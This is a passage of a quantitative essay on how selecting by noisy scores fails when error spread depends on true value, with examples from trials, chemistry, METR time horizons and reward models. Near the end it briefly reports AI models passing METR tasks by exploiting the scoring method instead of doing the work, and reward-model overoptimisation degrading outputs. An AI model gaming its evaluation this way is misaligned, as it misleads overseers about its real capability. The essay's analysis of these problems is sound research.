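This model is the same as the earlier one, except that candidates with negative values now have errors as wide as those of candidates with positive values of the same size. In the earlier model, candidates with negative values were scored exactly. The results below are again derived with standard tools.

To pass the threshold t, a candidate worth w needs an error of t − w and a candidate worth −w needs one of t + w. Both have spread w^γ. With normal noise, the chance of passing for the bad candidate is therefore smaller by a factor of about exp(−D), where

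D = ((t + w)² − (t − w)²)/(2w^(2γ)) = 2t/w^(2γ−1).

The typical survivor has a magnitude of w = γ^(1/(2(1+γ)))·t^(1/(1+γ)), as in the earlier model, so D scales as t^((2−γ)/(1+γ)). For γ below 2, D grows without limit and survivors with negative values disappear. At γ = 2, D tends to √2, so the number of survivors with negative values tends to exp(−√2), or about 0.24, times the number with positive values, which is about 20 per cent of all survivors. For γ above 2, D goes to zero and the survivors split evenly between positive and negative values.

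An even split in the limit doesn't by itself return the mean to the baseline, because the survivors' magnitudes keep growing. For γ above 2 the small remaining advantage of the good candidates gives a mean of approximately

γ^((1−γ)/(1+γ))·t^((3−γ)/(1+γ)).

The power of t is positive below γ = 3, zero at γ = 3 and negative above it.

| How the spread rises | Negative values among survivors, limit | Selected mean |
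|---|---|---|
| γ below 2 | None | Grows without limit |
| γ = 2 | About 20% | Grows without limit, like 0.68·t^(1/3) |
| γ between 2 and 3 | Half | Grows without limit, but more slowly |
| γ = 3 | Half | Levels off at 0.58 |
| γ above 3 | Half | Returns to the baseline of 0 |

Under normal noise, errors proportional to magnitude (γ = 1) do little harm. At a threshold of 14, only about one survivor in 2,500 has a negative value. With γ = 2 and a threshold of 43, 19 per cent of survivors have negative values, and the mean true value is 2.5, compared with 4.0 when negative values are scored exactly. With γ = 4, the mean is 0.33 at a threshold of 10, which 2.8 per cent of candidates pass, and 0.12 at a threshold of 700, which about one in 750,000 passes. But a γ above 3 is steep, because it means that errors widen more than eightfold when the magnitude doubles.

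Under power-law noise, however, the selected mean returns to the baseline for every γ, including for proportional errors, if V is symmetric about zero, the spread depends only on V's magnitude, and the moment conditions stated earlier hold. This is because the covariance between V and σ(V)^α is then zero. For example, if γ = 1 and the noise is symmetric and exceeds z with probability ½·z⁻³ for z above 1, the selected mean at a high threshold t is approximately 12/t. The mean is about 0.6 at t = 20, which about one candidate in 10,000 passes, and 0.12 at t = 100, which about one in 1.25 million passes. Under normal noise with γ = 1, equally strict selection would give means of about 3 and 4.

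## Spread that follows the score or a hidden factor

In the examples so far, a candidate's true value determined how wide its errors were. But the spread can also depend on something else. One proposal gets ten reviewers and another gets two, or one field has good data and another has almost none. To model this, give each candidate its own spread S and let the score be

U = V + S·Z,

where Z is standard normal and independent of V and S. Strong selection favours large S, so the outcome depends on whether S is related to V.

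### Random spread unrelated to value

In the first case, S is independent of V. Repeated measurements of any one candidate would then have normally distributed errors, but the errors S·Z across all candidates can have a heavy tail.

Student's t-distribution is an example. With ν degrees of freedom, it is the distribution of S times Z, where S is 1 divided by the square root of the average of ν independent squared standard normal variables. S is very large only if all ν squares are tiny, and the chance that S exceeds s falls like s^(−ν). The errors therefore have a power-law tail of index ν. With ν = 1, half the candidates have a spread below about 1.5, but 0.8 per cent have a spread above 100, and the error exceeds 100 about once in 314 draws.

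Since S·Z is independent of V, the theorems for independent error apply. If V is standard normal, the tail of S decides the result:

- If S has an upper limit, the selected mean grows without limit.
- If S is the positive half of a standard normal, the errors have an exponential tail and the mean levels off at 1.
- If S is exponential, lognormal or power-law, the mean returns to the baseline.

In the last case, each measurement has light-tailed noise, yet strong selection still does not raise the true value on average. So errors whose spread varies at random can make selection fail even though errors of any one fixed spread would not.

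Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated a market of 50 firms. Each firm has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a noise term that it keeps for life. In every period, the worst-performing 10 per cent of firms leave and new ones replace them. With normal noise, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. With t-distributed noise with one degree of freedom, the share rises at first but eventually falls back close to 50 per cent. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

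A single threshold, t, gives the same pattern, which we can calculate exactly. With the same two skill levels and the same t-distributed noise, the skilled share of passing firms peaks at two thirds when t = 1, which 37.5 per cent of all firms pass. The share falls to 53 per cent at t = 10 and 50.3 per cent at t = 100.

The decline in the skilled share depends on luck that lasts. When Denrell and colleagues redrew the noise in every period, the skilled share rose steadily even with the t-distribution, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests, none of which required an extreme performance. But the share can still fall without permanent luck if performance follows a random walk, with each period's luck added to what came before, and enough firms leave in each period.

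### Spread partly tied to value

A hidden factor can also affect both value and the spread of the error. For example, unusual research proposals might be worth more on average and be harder to judge. The link between value and spread would be loose, since some unusual proposals are worthless and some conventional ones are excellent.

To see how strong the link has to be, let log V and log S be jointly normal with zero means, standard deviations a and b, and correlation ρ. Suppose b is larger than a, so the spreads differ more than the values do. The following derivation uses standard tools and is not a published result.

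At a high threshold t, the likeliest way to pass is through a very large S. It is likelier than a value near t because S is more dispersed than V, and likelier than an extreme Z because normal tails fall so quickly. The typical survivor therefore has a spread close to t, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of t. Normal regression then gives the expected logarithm of V for a candidate with that spread, which is ρ·(a/b)·log S. Putting t for S and exponentiating, we find that the selected value scales to leading order as

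t^(ρ·a/b).

If ρ is positive, the selected mean grows without limit as the threshold rises, though often slowly. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and b is twice a, the exponent is 1/4, so the threshold must rise 16-fold to double the selected mean. If ρ = 0, the exponent is zero and the mean returns to the baseline. If ρ is negative, the mean falls towards zero, its lower bound because V is positive.

The table gives the selected mean at t = 1,000 for a = 1 and b = 2, computed by numerical integration. About one candidate in 8,000 passes in each case, and the baseline is 1.65.

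| Correlation of log V and log S | Exponent of t | Mean true value at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | −1/4 | 0.25 |

At ρ = 1 the spread is an exact function of value, S = V^(b/a), and the exponent a/b matches the earlier result for a spread of V^γ with γ = b/a. But if V is more dispersed than S, high scores come mainly from high values, and the selected mean grows in proportion to t at any correlation.

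Heavy-tailed noise again limits both the gain and the damage. If Z has a power-law tail of index α, the selected mean settles at the baseline times exp(αρab). With α = 3 and the table's other values, this is about 20 times the baseline when ρ = 0.5 and about a twentieth of it when ρ = −0.5.

Forecasting may be a field where the correlation is negative. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a big hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose, for example, that a careless forecaster predicts a big hit for a random 10 per cent of products, while a careful one does so only when the evidence is overwhelming and catches 5 per cent of the real hits. The careless forecaster correctly predicts twice as many hits. Someone who hires forecasters because they correctly predicted a big hit, and ignores their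 false alarms, will mostly hire careless ones.

### Judging the spread from the score

A selector often knows only the score, not S. A surprisingly high score can suggest a large error. If the probability of a large error rises fast enough with the score, a higher score can lower the expected true value.

Holden Karnofsky argued for an adjustment of this kind in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was criticizing donors who rank charities by rough calculations of the good done per dollar. He proposed treating such a calculation as a noisy measurement and averaging it with a prior (what one would expect before seeing the calculation), weighting each by one over its variance.

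Let the prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate u with error spread S then has an adjusted value of

u/(1 + S²).

Karnofsky considered an estimate X so rough that the truth "could easily be 0 or 2X", and set the error's standard deviation equal to the estimate itself. With S = u, the adjusted value is u/(1 + u²). It peaks at 0.5 when u = 1, then falls as the estimate rises, to 0.4 at u = 2 and about 0.1 at u = 10.

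He applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A naive expected-value calculation favors paying, however unlikely the threat, as long as the number is large enough. Under Karnofsky's rule, a threat against 100 people counts for less than a threat against one, and a threat against an enormous number counts for almost nothing.

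But the rule can't be literally true of a population of candidates. If S is independent of V, a candidate with a spread of 10 can easily score 2, and so can one with a spread of 1. The score therefore doesn't reveal the spread, though it does change the odds. The correct adjustment averages over the spreads that could have produced the score:

E[V | U = u] = u·E[1/(1 + S²) | U = u].

As u rises, the first factor grows and the second usually shrinks, because large spreads are more likely at high scores. Whether their product rises or falls depends on how spreads are distributed in the population. A rule that computes the adjusted value from u alone therefore requires a joint distribution of value and spread.

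Karnofsky's rule that the expected value falls like 1/u at a high score u is roughly right when V is standard normal and the pooled errors have a power-law tail. If the tail has index α, the expected value is approximately (α + 1)/u, so the constant is larger than the 1 in his rule. For t-distributed errors with one degree of freedom, the expected value at u = 10 is about 0.2, whereas his rule gives 0.1. The constant is 1 only if the spread is almost completely unknown, with every order of magnitude from 1 up to some enormous limit equally likely.

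### Two models with an explicit spread

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) derived the adjustment from a distribution of spreads. His selector reads the results of 2,000 medical trials. The quality of the treatments is standard normal, and the noise has spread 1 in half the trials and spread 3 in the other half. A selector who knew each trial's spread should estimate a treatment's quality as 50 per cent of its result for spread 1 and 10 per cent for spread 3, and could re-rank the treatments accordingly. But Neyman's selector can't tell which trials are which.

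Using Bayes' rule, the probability that a result u came from a trial with spread 1 is

r = √5·exp(−u²/5) / (√5·exp(−u²/5) + 1),

and the expected quality is r·(0.5u) + (1 − r)·(0.1u). Calculated from this formula, the expected quality goes up, down and up again:

| Trial result u | Chance that the spread is 1 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
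| 6.4 | Under 0.1% | 0.64 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 1.00 |

Between 2.6 and 4.5, a better result means a worse treatment on average, because the reader's confidence in the trial falls faster than the result improves. Above that range, the reader is already almost certain that the spread is 3, so confidence barely falls further and a better result again means a better treatment on average.

The dip is much shallower for a selector who keeps everything above a threshold, because the selected items also include those with the highest scores. Their mean quality peaks at about 0.61 at t = 2, falls to 0.58 at t = 3.5 and then rises again. A selector who tightened the cut from the top 17 per cent to the top 7 per cent would hardly notice the drop.

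Neyman then let the spread follow a lognormal distribution, with most trials between 1 and 3. The expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, then falls and never recovers. Because the spread has no upper limit, a noisier trial can always explain a more extreme result. No result is enough for the reader to conclude that a treatment is in the top quarter. If the reader tried four treatments at random, one of them would probably be better than the one that looks best from the trial results.

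How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. Fabien Roger simulated variations on the model in a comment and concluded that if the noise is smaller than the differences in quality, even if only by a factor of two, readers can probably take the results at face value except in unusual circumstances. He added that the comparison between noise and differences in quality matters most in the tails.

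Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied a similar effect in a game where one success made the next more likely. They simulated five million players over 50 rounds, each a success or a failure. Every player drew a skill level and a dependency, which determined how much one round's outcome affected the next (The Doctor Will See You Now). According to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*, the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players further down the rankings.

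A simplified version, with numbers chosen here, shows why. Each player plays 50 rounds, and their skill is a success rate of 0.4 or 0.6, equally likely. Half the players have independent rounds, while the other half get their first result in all 50. The number of successes is an unbiased measure of skill for both kinds of player, but its spread is about 3.5 for the independent players and 24.5 for the dependent ones.

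A player with 50 successes is then almost certainly a dependent one who won the first round. That win is weak evidence of skill, so the player's expected success rate is only 0.52. A player with 30 successes must be independent, and 30 wins in 50 separate rounds are strong evidence of skill, so the expected rate is 0.597. The effect is symmetrical, so a player with no successes has an expected rate of 0.48, well above the 0.403 of a player with 20. The top scorers are still better than the average player, whose rate is 0.5, as the result for independent error implies.

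The same question comes up for products when buyers copy each other. In *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu ask whether an informed observer should expect products with a higher market share to have lower quality on average. The observer would have to judge how much of a high market share came from copying.

### When a higher estimate is still good news

These declines depend on true values being light-tailed or bounded. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected to the choice of prior. He thought neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution was right for Pascal's mugging. Even for health programmes in poor countries, he considered the lognormal only a useful approximation, because some programmes do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit.

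The prior matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. If we keep Karnofsky's assumption that the error spread equals the estimate but give V a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as the estimate grows, instead of falling to zero. Exaggerating a large claim further then makes it neither less nor more credible. With a power-law prior whose index is above 1, the adjusted value still declines, but more slowly than 1/u if the index is below 2.

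If the noise has a known, fixed size, a heavy-tailed prior reverses the advice. One commenter on Neyman's post reports that more than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials, each measured in standard errors, fit a t-distribution with one degree of freedom very well. The commenter concludes that readers should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all. That analysis requires each trial's standard error, which Neyman's reader doesn't know. Standard errors also leave out the flaws in a trial's design that Neyman thinks cause most of the noise.

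The link between the error's spread and value matters at least as much as the prior. Karnofsky writes that his analysis carries over to lognormal distributions by taking logarithms, and GiveWell hosts a derivation with a lognormal prior and a lognormal error that multiplies the true value. (The multiplier's stated mean is 1, but the formulas give it a median of 1.) In this version, the error's spread is proportional to the true value, not to the estimate, so the adjusted value always rises with the estimate, as in the earlier lognormal example.

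For an estimate of 100, Karnofsky's rule gives an adjusted value of 0.01, while the lognormal example, with a log-spread of 1 for both value and multiplier, gives 16.5. For the adjusted value to fall as the estimate rises in the lognormal version, the multiplier would have to become less reliable at higher estimates. For example, if the multiplier's log-spread equals log u, the adjusted value of log V is log u/(1 + (log u)²), which is Karnofsky's formula on the log scale.

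Someone who says an estimate "could be off by 100 per cent" may mean either version. A higher estimate is still good news if the error is a percentage of the true value, but it can be bad news if a high estimate is mainly a sign that the method has broken down.

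## Whether real measurement errors grow with the quantity measured

Chemists can find out how their instruments' errors behave, because they can prepare samples that contain a known amount of a substance. They often assume that the standard deviation of the error is proportional to the concentration, but near zero that would imply an almost perfect measurement. For tiny amounts they often assume a constant standard deviation instead, which fails for larger ones. Rocke and Lorenzato (1995), in *A Two-Component Model for Measurement Error in Analytical Chemistry*, combined the two:

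reading = α + β·V·e^η + ε.

Here V is the true amount, α is the average reading for a blank sample, and β converts amounts into readings. The errors η and ε are independent and normal with mean zero. Subtracting α and dividing by β gives a score of the form VW + Y, where W is a multiplicative error and Y is an independent additive error.

They fitted the model to gas chromatography measurements of toluene in amounts from 5 to 15,000 picograms. The standard deviation of η was 0.103, and that of ε was equivalent to 3.7 picograms. The table is calculated from these figures.

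| True amount (picograms) | Spread of the error (picograms) | Spread as a share of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 75% |
| 36 | 5.3 | 15% |
| 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 104 | 10% |
| 15,000 | 1,560 | 10% |

The constant error is larger below about 36 picograms, and the proportional error is larger above that. The spread grows about 400-fold over the whole range, but this does no harm to someone looking for the most contaminated samples. For any given pair of errors, a larger amount gives a higher reading, so the mean amount in the selected samples can't fall below the baseline. If the amounts are lognormal with a log-spread of 1 and mostly well above 36 picograms, the expected amount at a one-in-a-million cutoff is about 98 per cent of what perfect selection would give.

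### Time horizons of AI models

Most selectors have no samples with known true values. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is one example. It rates each AI model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which the model should succeed half the time. In its Time Horizon 1.1 release of January 2026, METR (2026) gave these estimates for an early version of GPT-4 and for Claude Opus 4.5:

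| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) | Width (minutes) | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 559 | 4.3 |

The interval is about a hundred times wider for the stronger model, but the ratio of its bounds is the same. We would expect this if the error were proportional to the horizon. The release lists five other models with both old and new estimates, and their ratios lie between 2.7 and 4.7.

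However, these intervals are weaker evidence than they look. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling its own task families, tasks and runs, so they measure how much the estimate would change with a different draw of similar tasks, not how far it is from the truth. Nobody knows any model's true horizon, so nobody can compare errors with true values as the chemists did.

The ratio also depends on how many tasks METR has near a model's level. With the previous set of tasks, the interval for the same Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a ratio of 11.5. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, which helped lower the ratio. The ratio rose again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the wide interval to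 a test that the best models have nearly exhausted. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the relative error therefore grows near the top of the test, because there are too few hard tasks.

The January figures also contained a mistake that the intervals didn't reflect. In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting method had penalised steep curves, which tended to raise the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting this reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. With this kind of error, the average error changes with the true value but the spread does not.

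### Errors in the human task times

The same March post contains more direct evidence of proportional error, in the human times that METR uses to rate task difficulty. For tasks that several people had completed, the post modelled each time as the task's true length multiplied by independent lognormal noise, with the same log-spread for every task. This fitted reasonably well, with "no clear heteroskedasticity" left over. The relative error didn't visibly depend on the task's length, so the error in minutes grew roughly in proportion to that length.

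The log-spread was 0.78 for a single person's time, so 80 per cent of times fall within about a factor of three of the true length. For tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, METR used researchers' estimates, whose log-spread was 1.05, about the same as for the oil-lease bids.

METR concludes, as the lognormal example would suggest, that most of the longest tasks in its collection are probably shorter than their listed times. To estimate how much this matters, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60 per cent.

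This evidence has gaps too. In the post, each task's "true" length was the geometric mean of the same times whose errors were being measured. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so the constant log-spread is least certain for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

The listed human times could also be too low for harder tasks, because METR averages only the successful attempts and people presumably fail more often on those tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR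 may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

Whether an error grows with the true value also depends on the units. These errors are roughly proportional to the horizon when we measure it in minutes, and roughly constant when we measure it on a log scale. The models rank the same on both scales, so a selector picks the same ones. But a selector who cares about minutes averages a different quantity from one who cares about doublings.

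Neither unit is an even scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may also partly explain why GPT-4's interval is wide, because if 2-minute and 10-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, its success rates can't show where between them its horizon lies. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wide at least partly because METR has few long tasks, so the matching ratios of 4.3 could be a coincidence.

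METR has since published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

### Reward models and judges

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to score each response. Here the true value is the quality of the response, and the score is the proxy.

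In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether such scores have heavy tails. They used two small open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on those texts were also checked with the Hill estimator, which calculates a power-law index from the largest values in a sample. If the tail were heavy, the estimate should stabilize as the number of values included changes, but it didn't. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

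Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also had a program search for high-scoring text by changing tokens step by step. The best text it found scored only about 2.2, and the chatbot would write that text about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, though they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The result applies to two small models of that time and may not hold for later ones.

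Even a perfect measurement of this tail would not show whether the errors widen with quality. In the earlier example with two groups and normal noise, the upper tail of the scores is nearly the same whichever group has the wider errors. A test for heavy tails would correctly find light tails in both cases, yet strict selection keeps almost only good candidates if the good group has the wider errors and almost only worthless ones if the worthless group does.

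Telling these cases apart requires responses of known quality. Kwa and colleagues had only the scores, so they could not measure the error. Rescoring the same response doesn't help, because a reward model normally gives it the same score each time. The model's errors vary between responses of equal quality, and finding such responses requires a better judge of quality than the reward model.

There is indirect evidence that the errors depend on quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually makes the responses worse. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, because this decline shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They also allow that their search may have missed a heavy tail, or that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Even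 if the errors do depend on quality, the decline doesn't show how. The reward models might consistently overrate certain bad responses, or they might rate bad responses correctly on average but with a wide spread.

Developers also ask language models to grade work directly. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. That finding is about overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models made larger errors on better arguments.

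### Scales with a top mark

Human reviewers and AI judges often have to use a scale with a maximum, such as 10 points. Suppose a reviewer's impression of a proposal is its true quality, which may exceed 10, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer records any impression above 10 as 10. The next table and the examples after it are calculated directly from these assumptions, not from data on real reviewers.

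| True quality | Average rating | Spread of the rating | Chance of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.99 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 9 | 8.92 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.60 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 11 | 9.92 | 0.26 | 84% |
| 12 | 9.99 | 0.08 | 98% |

The spread falls towards the top because the cap compresses differences in quality along with the noise. This resembles the dangerous case where the best candidates have the narrowest errors, but the cap doesn't change which proposals reach any threshold up to 10. The only loss is that all the proposals rated 10 are tied. If true quality is normal with mean 7 and standard deviation 1.5, about 4.8 per cent of proposals get a 10, and their average quality is 9.6. A funder who can afford only 1 per cent of proposals has to draw lots among them. With an open-ended scale, the funder could have chosen the 1 per cent with the highest ratings, whose average quality would have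 been 10.3.

The cap restricts errors more if 10 is also the highest possible quality and ratings are right on average at every quality. A proposal worth 9 can then be overrated by at most 1 point, while one worth 5 can be overrated by up to 5. If the rating U lies between 0 and 10 and averages the true quality v, then U·(10 − U) is never negative, so the variance of the rating is at most v(10 − v). The largest possible standard deviation is therefore 5 for a proposal worth 5, 3 for one worth 9, and zero for one worth 10. Near the top of such a scale, the best candidates can't have the widest errors, which is the pattern that helped selection on an open-ended scale.

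For example, suppose half the proposals are solid, worth 9, and are rated 8.5 or 9.5 with equal chance. The other half are divisive, worth 5, and are rated 0 or 10 with equal chance. The mean worth of all proposals is 7. A minimum rating of 9 keeps half of each group, so the mean stays at 7. A minimum of 9.6 keeps only divisive proposals, so the mean falls to 5.

Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because a bounded score can't contain the enormous errors that cause it. But the divisive proposals show that a bounded score can still push the mean below the baseline when the errors depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues also warn that a bound can cause new errors. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

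### When the score stops tracking the value

All of these models treat the score as the true value plus noise. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's original post objected that this misrepresents Goodhart's law. People choose a proxy because it tracks the true value in ordinary situations, but in other situations it may be unrelated to the value or even inversely related. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumber humans. An expert's opinion of a research plan is normally informative, but not if the plan contains text designed to manipulate the expert. The reviewer didn't expect such failures to behave like independent noise.

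Thomas and Kwa had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that the score can always be written as V + X, because X is defined as the score minus V, though they admitted that X might be unnatural to single out. They said earlier work had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, and they wanted to know whether selection can fail even without such a conflict. They thought the failures the reviewer had in mind were probably more important overall, but they were not trying to model them.

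Both sides have a point. The formula for the selected mean holds for any joint distribution of scores and true values, including one with dummies in it. The trouble is that measurements of ordinary candidates don't reveal that distribution. To see how much this can matter, take the earlier lognormal example with s = τ = 1 and replace one candidate in 10,000 with a counterfeit that is worth nothing and scores 1,000:

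| Threshold | Share of counterfeits among survivors | Mean true value | Mean without counterfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | 1% | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| 504 | 99% | 0.4 | 43 |

At the lower threshold, which keeps the top 1 per cent, the counterfeits have little effect. At the higher one, the selected mean is well below the baseline of 1.65. A selector who had checked 5,000 past candidates against their true values would have a 61 per cent chance of having found no counterfeits. In that case, the errors in the sample would look perfectly multiplicative and support the wrong prediction. The guarantee for multiplicative error doesn't apply to counterfeits, because no positive multiplier can turn a value of zero into a high score.

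METR has a similar problem, because AI models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the work. According to METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores where necessary. A confidence interval based on resampling the original scores would not have revealed those errors, because resampling counts every pass as genuine.

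## Selecting well when error spread varies

A selector who knows how the errors behave can correct the estimates, pick different candidates, or both. The estimates need correcting even when the error spread is constant. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the effect with this example in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures, but the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values move further apart.

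Smith and Winkler, like Karnofsky, recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which usually pulls high estimates down. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism".

This adjustment doesn't always change the choice. If the errors of all candidates follow the same law and E[V | U = u] rises with u, the adjusted score is an increasing function of the original score, so the ranking stays the same. This is true in the lognormal example, where the expected true value is a power of the score. The adjustment still matters when the selector has to decide whether the top candidate is worth its cost. For example, a proposal that scores 10 and costs 6 appears worthwhile, but it isn't if its adjusted score is 5.

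The ranking does change if the expected value falls as the score rises over some range, as it did when a high score indicated a large error. It also changes if the selector can tell that some scores are more reliable than others.

If the true value V is standard normal and a candidate's error is normal with standard deviation S, the expected true value at score u is u/(1 + S²), as in Karnofsky's formula. A proposal that scores 2 with S = 0.5 therefore has a higher expected value (1.6) than one that scores 3 with S = 2 (0.6).

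In a large pool, this can double the gain from selection. Suppose half the candidates have S = 0.5, the other half have S = 2, and the selector keeps the top 1 per cent. Ranking by raw score fills 99.9 per cent of the places with badly measured candidates, and the selected mean is 1.09. Ranking by u/(1 + S²) fills 99.9 per cent of the places with well-measured ones, and the mean is 2.17. Perfect selection would give 2.67. (These figures come from direct calculation.)

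### Taking logs

Taking logs turns proportional error into noise of constant spread, as in the lognormal example. A 10 per cent error is about 0.1 on the natural-log scale whether the value is 10 or 10,000. Standard methods that assume constant spread therefore work on log scores.

Taking the log of a single score doesn't change the ranking, but when each candidate has several scores, averaging their logs can produce a different ranking from averaging the scores. Suppose one candidate scores 10 and 10, and another scores 2 and 32. The ordinary averages are 10 and 17, so the second candidate wins. Averaging the logs and converting back gives 10 and 8, so the first one wins. If the log-errors are normal with the same spread for everyone, the average log contains all the information in the scores about V, and the first candidate is the better choice.

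Taking logs evens out the error spread only when that spread is proportional to the true value V. If the spread is k·V^γ and small compared with V, the spread of the log score is about k·V^(γ−1), which is constant only when γ = 1. With γ = 2, it still rises with V. With constant noise (γ = 0), taking logs makes an even spread uneven, with the widest errors at the lowest values.

Taking logs causes problems near zero when measurements have both a proportional and an additive error, as the toluene readings do. For a sample of 5 picograms, about 9 per cent of readings are zero or negative and have no logarithm. Dropping them would leave readings that are too high on average. A reading of 0.05 picograms from the same sample has a logarithm, but it is off by 4.6 on the log scale, about 45 times the typical proportional error. True values can also be zero or negative. Adding a constant to every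 score before taking logs avoids undefined values, but the spread of proportional errors is then no longer constant.

A selector who averages on the log scale also has to get back to the mean. If log V, given the scores, is normal with mean m and variance q, the mean of V is exp(m + q/2), as in the lognormal derivation, and exp(m) is only the median. (If the multiplier has mean 1 and log-spread τ, the selector must first add τ²/2 to each log score.)

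Leaving out the q/2 can change which candidate is chosen when some are measured better than others. For example, if one candidate has m = 1 and q = 0.1 and another has m = 0.8 and q = 0.8, their medians are 2.7 and 2.2, but their means are 2.9 and 3.3. The second candidate is probably worth less than the first, but it is more likely to be exceptionally valuable.

### When precision predicts value

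All these adjustments need a prior. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the scores of all the candidates help determine the prior. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a similar paper did the same a year later. Economists often use empirical Bayes, a related approach that estimates the prior from the scores and then treats it as known.

Standard empirical Bayes methods assume that a candidate's standard error carries no information about its true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead. Its main example is the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each US Census tract fare as adults. Tracts where such children do well tend to have fewer of them, so the estimates for those tracts rest on smaller samples and are noisier. The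 spread of the error therefore tends to rise with the true value because of sample size rather than proportional error.

The standard method pulls noisy estimates strongly towards the overall average. That average is too low for these tracts, so the method underrates many of the best places.

Suppose half the candidates have error spread S = 1 and true values that average 0, while the other half have S = 2 and true values that average 2. Within each half, the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. One candidate from each half scores 3. A selector who ignores the link between spread and value uses the pooled mean of 1 and variance of 2 for both, and estimates true values of 2.33 for the precise candidate and 1.67 for the noisy one. Using each group's own mean and variance gives 1.5 and 2.2, so the noisy candidate is the better choice.

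Chen's method, called CLOSE, extends this to standard errors that vary continuously:

1. Regress the scores on their standard errors, to estimate the mean m(S) and the standard deviation g(S) of the true values at each S. The scores at a given S have variance g(S)² + S², so subtracting S² leaves the part that comes from true value.
2. Rescale each score to (U − m(S))/g(S), and estimate the shape of the distribution that the rescaled true values have in common.
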